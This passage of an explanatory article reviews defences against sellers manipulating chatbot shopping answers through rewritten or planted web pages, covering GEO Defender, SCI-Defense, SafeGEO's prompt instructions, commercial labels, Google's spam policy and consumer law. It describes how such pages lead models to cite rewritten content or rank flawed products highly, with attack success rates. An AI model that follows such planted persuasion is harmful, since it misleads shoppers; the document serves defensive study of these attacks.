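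Some rewritten pages still reach the large model. The second stage therefore adds written rules to the model's prompt to help it decide whether to use each page as normal evidence, only as a fallback, or not at all. To produce the rules, the researchers had the model answer practice questions and sorted the answers into successes and failures. An answer failed if it relied on the rewritten page or excluded useful honest pages. A language model compared the two groups and proposed adding, refining, merging or deleting rules. Some rules protect honest pages, because these also contain statistics and references.

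### What the test shows

Both stages of GEO Defender learned from only 36 examples, made by applying three rewriting methods to pages for 12 queries. The test used 88 other queries and seven methods, four of them absent from those examples, for a total of 616 lists of ten pages, with one rewritten page in each list. On average, five large models cited the rewritten page in 50.3% of answers without a defence and in 6.2% with GEO Defender.

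The next table separates the two stages for GPT-5.5. The last column compares the number of citations to honest pages with the number when nobody had rewritten any page.

| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations to honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The reranker accounts for most of the reduction in citations of rewritten pages and keeps almost all the honest evidence. The written rules halve the remaining citations of rewritten pages but make GPT-5.5 less likely to cite anything. Across all five models, honest citations came to 94.1% with the full defence and 87.8% without it.

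On average, the loss in answer quality was negligible. GPT-5.5 compared the defended answers with answers based on the unaltered pages, and the mean difference was −0.01 on a scale from −2 to 2. But results varied a lot, and GPT-5.5 judged the defended answer worse in about a quarter of cases and better in another quarter. Quality fell slightly but measurably (−0.12) when GPT-5.5 also wrote the answers.

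The 50.3% figure probably overstates how much damage the rewriting did. The reranker keeps five of the ten pages, so a randomly chosen page has an even chance of reaching the large model. The rewritten page reached it in 345 of the 616 cases, or 56%. Li and colleagues do not report how often the models cited the same page before the rewrite, and many of the "successful attacks" may be ordinary citations of a relevant page.

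The rewrites keep the facts, so GEO Defender may also demote accurate information because of how it is presented. The researchers rewrote only the attack pages, so the test doesn't show how the defence treats honest pages edited by a chatbot, such as a shop's returns policy. The queries are also not specifically about shopping, and none of the seven methods was designed to evade this defence.

### Detecting persuasion

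An older kind of detector looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability. It can catch gibberish but not fluent marketing. In Li and colleagues' test, such a filter flagged 2.4% of the rewritten pages and 4.5% of the honest ones.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) screens product listings for persuasion instead. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, comparisons that disparage competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. In practice, the system flags a listing when its highest score reaches about 0.8. It then moves the listing to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, so a seller could appeal. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance.

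The test included 1,152 attacks that a program had repeatedly revised until they worked or it ran out of attempts. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of those written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. It did much less well against some other techniques:

| Text added or rewritten | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Fake social proof | 100% |
| Invented expert quotations | 69.8% |
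| Invented references | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| Confident tone | 2.1% |
| List of every conceivable use | 0.8% |

Several of these techniques hardly moved a product up the ranking in the same study, so missing them may not matter much. The more serious problem is that SCI-Defense, by design, doesn't check whether claims are true or relevant. It would find no persuasive device in a calm, accurate page that omits a high return fee, but might mistake a candid reviewer who compares ten mattresses and ends with a verdict for an attacker. The honest texts in the test were mostly Amazon listings, so the 1.2% rate may not apply to reviews. Yu and colleagues also report that TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's affiliations, already uses the system.

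### Checking the evidence first

SafeGEO, the benchmark in which sellers' pages hid a product's flaw, also tested five defences that change only the model's instructions. The table shows how often the unsuitable product still reached the top three.

| Instruction to the model | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Require clear support for important claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
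| Give reasons and citations for each top choice | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Check evidence for and against claims before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
| Compare claims across all the sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Disregard text that tries to direct the model | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Truthful page, no extra instruction | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |

Telling the models to check the evidence before ranking worked best for all three. Asking for reasons and citations sometimes made the rankings worse, perhaps because a model can easily find a citation for a choice it has already made. Wen and colleagues found that even with the best instruction, the unsuitable product ranked in the top three far more often than it did when the page was truthful.

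An evidence check can catch a misleading page only if other evidence reveals the flaw, as other pages in the model's input could in SafeGEO. If a mattress maker leaves out the return fee and no other retrieved page mentions it, the check will pass the page. The percentages reported for the three defences don't show which would work best on the same page, because GEO Defender was tested on rewrites that kept the facts, SCI-Defense on open persuasion, and SafeGEO on pages that misled by omission or false claims. Of the three, GEO Defender has the best evidence against fluent promotion with accurate facts, but it detects the rewriting, not the commercial interest behind it.

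### Who published the page

A simpler idea is to tell the model to check who published a page and to distrust sellers' claims about their own products. None of these three studies tests that instruction alone. In SafeGEO, Gemma ranked an office chair first even after identifying the page as seller-controlled, which is one reason to doubt that the instruction would work. Models may also give too much weight to certain sources. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examines how AI agents favour items because of their source, and how to reduce this.

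Another option is to require support from independent sources. Li and colleagues tested a mild version of this, a prompt telling the model to prefer corroborated claims and not to rely on a suspicious page alone. It reduced citations of the rewritten page only from 50.3% to 47.0%. GPT-5.5 became more cautious about every page. Its citations of the rewritten page fell further, from 45.5% to 36.4%, but its citations of honest pages also fell, from 89.7% to 71.7%.

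A strict rule might work better, but someone has to define independence, because five affiliate sites that reword one brochure are separate publishers relying on the same source. ChatGPT's programming interface (API), at least, usually retrieves enough pages to look further. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) found in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* that its searches for product questions returned pages from 13.5 websites on average, while its answers cited 2.6. The system could search the uncited pages for disagreement, which would also address Consumer Reports' concern that chatbots tend to present one answer and are less good at showing competing information.

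### Labels inside the answer

The chatbot could also tell the user when a cited page belongs to a seller or earns a commission. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose labels in the answer itself. A label would appear only when a page that the model had in its input or cited for an important claim contains a clear signal, such as an affiliate link or the code that marks a link as sponsored.

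One objection to labelling commercial pages is that the labels will often be wrong, and that they can reduce trust in a page whether or not it is accurate. Proponents accept this risk and suggest using only reliable signals, adding a note that a commercial link doesn't make a claim false, and testing the labels on users. These precautions are sensible, but labelling pages only when the evidence is clear will miss many commercial pages. For example, a software company can recommend its own product in a "best software" list on its blog without using an affiliate link. To detect this, the system would have to match the website's owner with the recommended brand.

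Labels that rely on publishers' own disclosures will miss even more. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Mathur and colleagues that found disclosures on only about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) describes software that searches for the disclaimers and page structures typical of advertorials. A chatbot could use a similar tool, but an advertorial with no disclaimer would be harder to find. Publishers would also have less reason to disclose if honest labels led to fewer recommendations.

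A label for seller-owned pages would cover the sites of manufacturers and brands, but not editorial and review sites, many of which earn commissions. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, manufacturers and brands made up 16.1% of the websites shown with Google's AI Overviews, while editorial and review sites made up 56.7% of those shown in ChatGPT. The researchers consider these source categories exploratory.

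Readers may also overlook a label next to a single citation when the answer sounds like personal advice. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7%, and linked its citations to a median of only 39% of the answer's text.

### Google's spam policy

Google's spam policy is the most direct rule against content made to manipulate AI answers. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing spam rules also apply to AI responses in Search, without adding new prohibitions. Google can rank an offending site lower or remove it from results, using automated systems and human reviewers.

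The policy applies to website owners who want to appear in Google Search, not to what OpenAI retrieves or which pages any developer uses for training. It also allows a good deal of commercial text. Google treats an affiliate page as spam if it copies the merchant's description and adds nothing, but approves of original reviews, testing and comparisons.

Google treats some third-party content differently depending on location. If a payday-loan advertiser places a page on a respected university's website to benefit from the university's ranking, Google may penalise the page in most of the world. In the European Economic Area, it may instead rank that part of the website separately, without a penalty. The page could therefore be more visible to a chatbot that uses Google's European results.

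Google has also warned marketers against tactics such as listicles. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Mueller, who works at Google, advised against them because Google's systems would eventually detect them. *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example* (Southern, 2026) describes a similar message from Google's marketing account in November.

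Self-promotional lists appear to be losing ground in AI Overviews. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a newer analysis by Ray, the consultant who had earlier found that 69% of such citations went to companies the overview didn't recommend. That figure had risen to 83% in the newer analysis. Ray sells advice to companies that Google has penalised, and the figures don't show whether the policy caused the change. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why manipulation is hard to stop at the source.

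### Consumer law

Advertising law gives consumers more formal protection, but most of it concerns the seller and the publisher. The table lists the main rules and who has to follow them.

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| US endorsement and review rules | Sellers, reviewers and agencies | Disclose payment; don't use fake reviews or falsely independent review sites |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that deal with consumers | Don't mislead consumers or hide paid promotion |
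| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT | Assess systemic risks, undergo audits, give researchers data |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers and some publishers of AI text | Mark text as AI-generated |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Sellers and businesses that publish reviews | Don't post fake reviews; take steps to prevent them |

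A US federal rule on reviews, in effect since October 2024, bars companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. Amerisleep did something close to this with its ".org" sites. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a software company that ranks itself first on a blog that carries its own name, because the company may not be claiming independence.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues want policymakers to clarify that undisclosed commercial influence in a chatbot's answer can also count as deceptive marketing. This would move some responsibility to the company that runs the chatbot, though that company may have received no money from the seller and may not know that a publisher did.

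The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires a search service to disclose when a seller has paid it for a higher ranking. This duty probably doesn't apply to a chatbot when a mattress maker pays a reviewer or a generative engine optimisation (GEO) agency, because the chatbot's provider hasn't been paid.

The Digital Services Act applies more directly to the chatbot company. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must therefore address systemic risks, including risks to online shoppers, and allow independent audits. The law doesn't specifically require a label on each recommendation that draws on a seller's page.

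Those audits will need to cover what consumers see. Wen, Zhang and colleagues estimate that researchers could audit chatbots through public APIs for $50 to $300. But when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT's website and API almost simultaneously, the two shared only 12% of the websites they displayed. The API showed more manufacturers and brands, so an API audit could exaggerate how often ordinary users see sellers' pages.

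Sadeddine and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires disclosure of AI use, through machine-readable marks on AI-generated output and a notice on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. A shopper could learn from such a mark that a machine wrote a list of mattresses, but not that a mattress maker paid for it.

The UK's rules on fake reviews took effect in April 2025, and the competition regulator can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The rules require businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones, but an accurate affiliate review with a clear notice isn't fake.

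In China, the internet regulator's action against "AI data poisoning" mainly threatens the agencies and sellers who plant the text. Since 2023, Chinese advertising rules have also required publishers to mark product reviews as advertisements when they come with shopping links.

### Where the notice disappears

Most disclosure rules assume that a person will read the page. If a chatbot repeats NCOA's mattress recommendation without the commission notice, perhaps nobody has broken such a rule, because NCOA disclosed its commission and no mattress maker paid the chatbot company for the answer.

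A chatbot that uses web search can fairly easily pass on a page's disclosure notice, because the system has the page's text and address. A regulator could require this without making the chatbot company investigate every publisher's contracts.

An answer from memory is harder to label, because there is no page to check and the model may have learned the recommendation without its disclosure notice. A developer could make its chatbot search the web before recommending any product, so that there is always a source to label. That would tell users more about who wrote the advice, but it would also give sellers more opportunities to influence the advice through the pages they publish.
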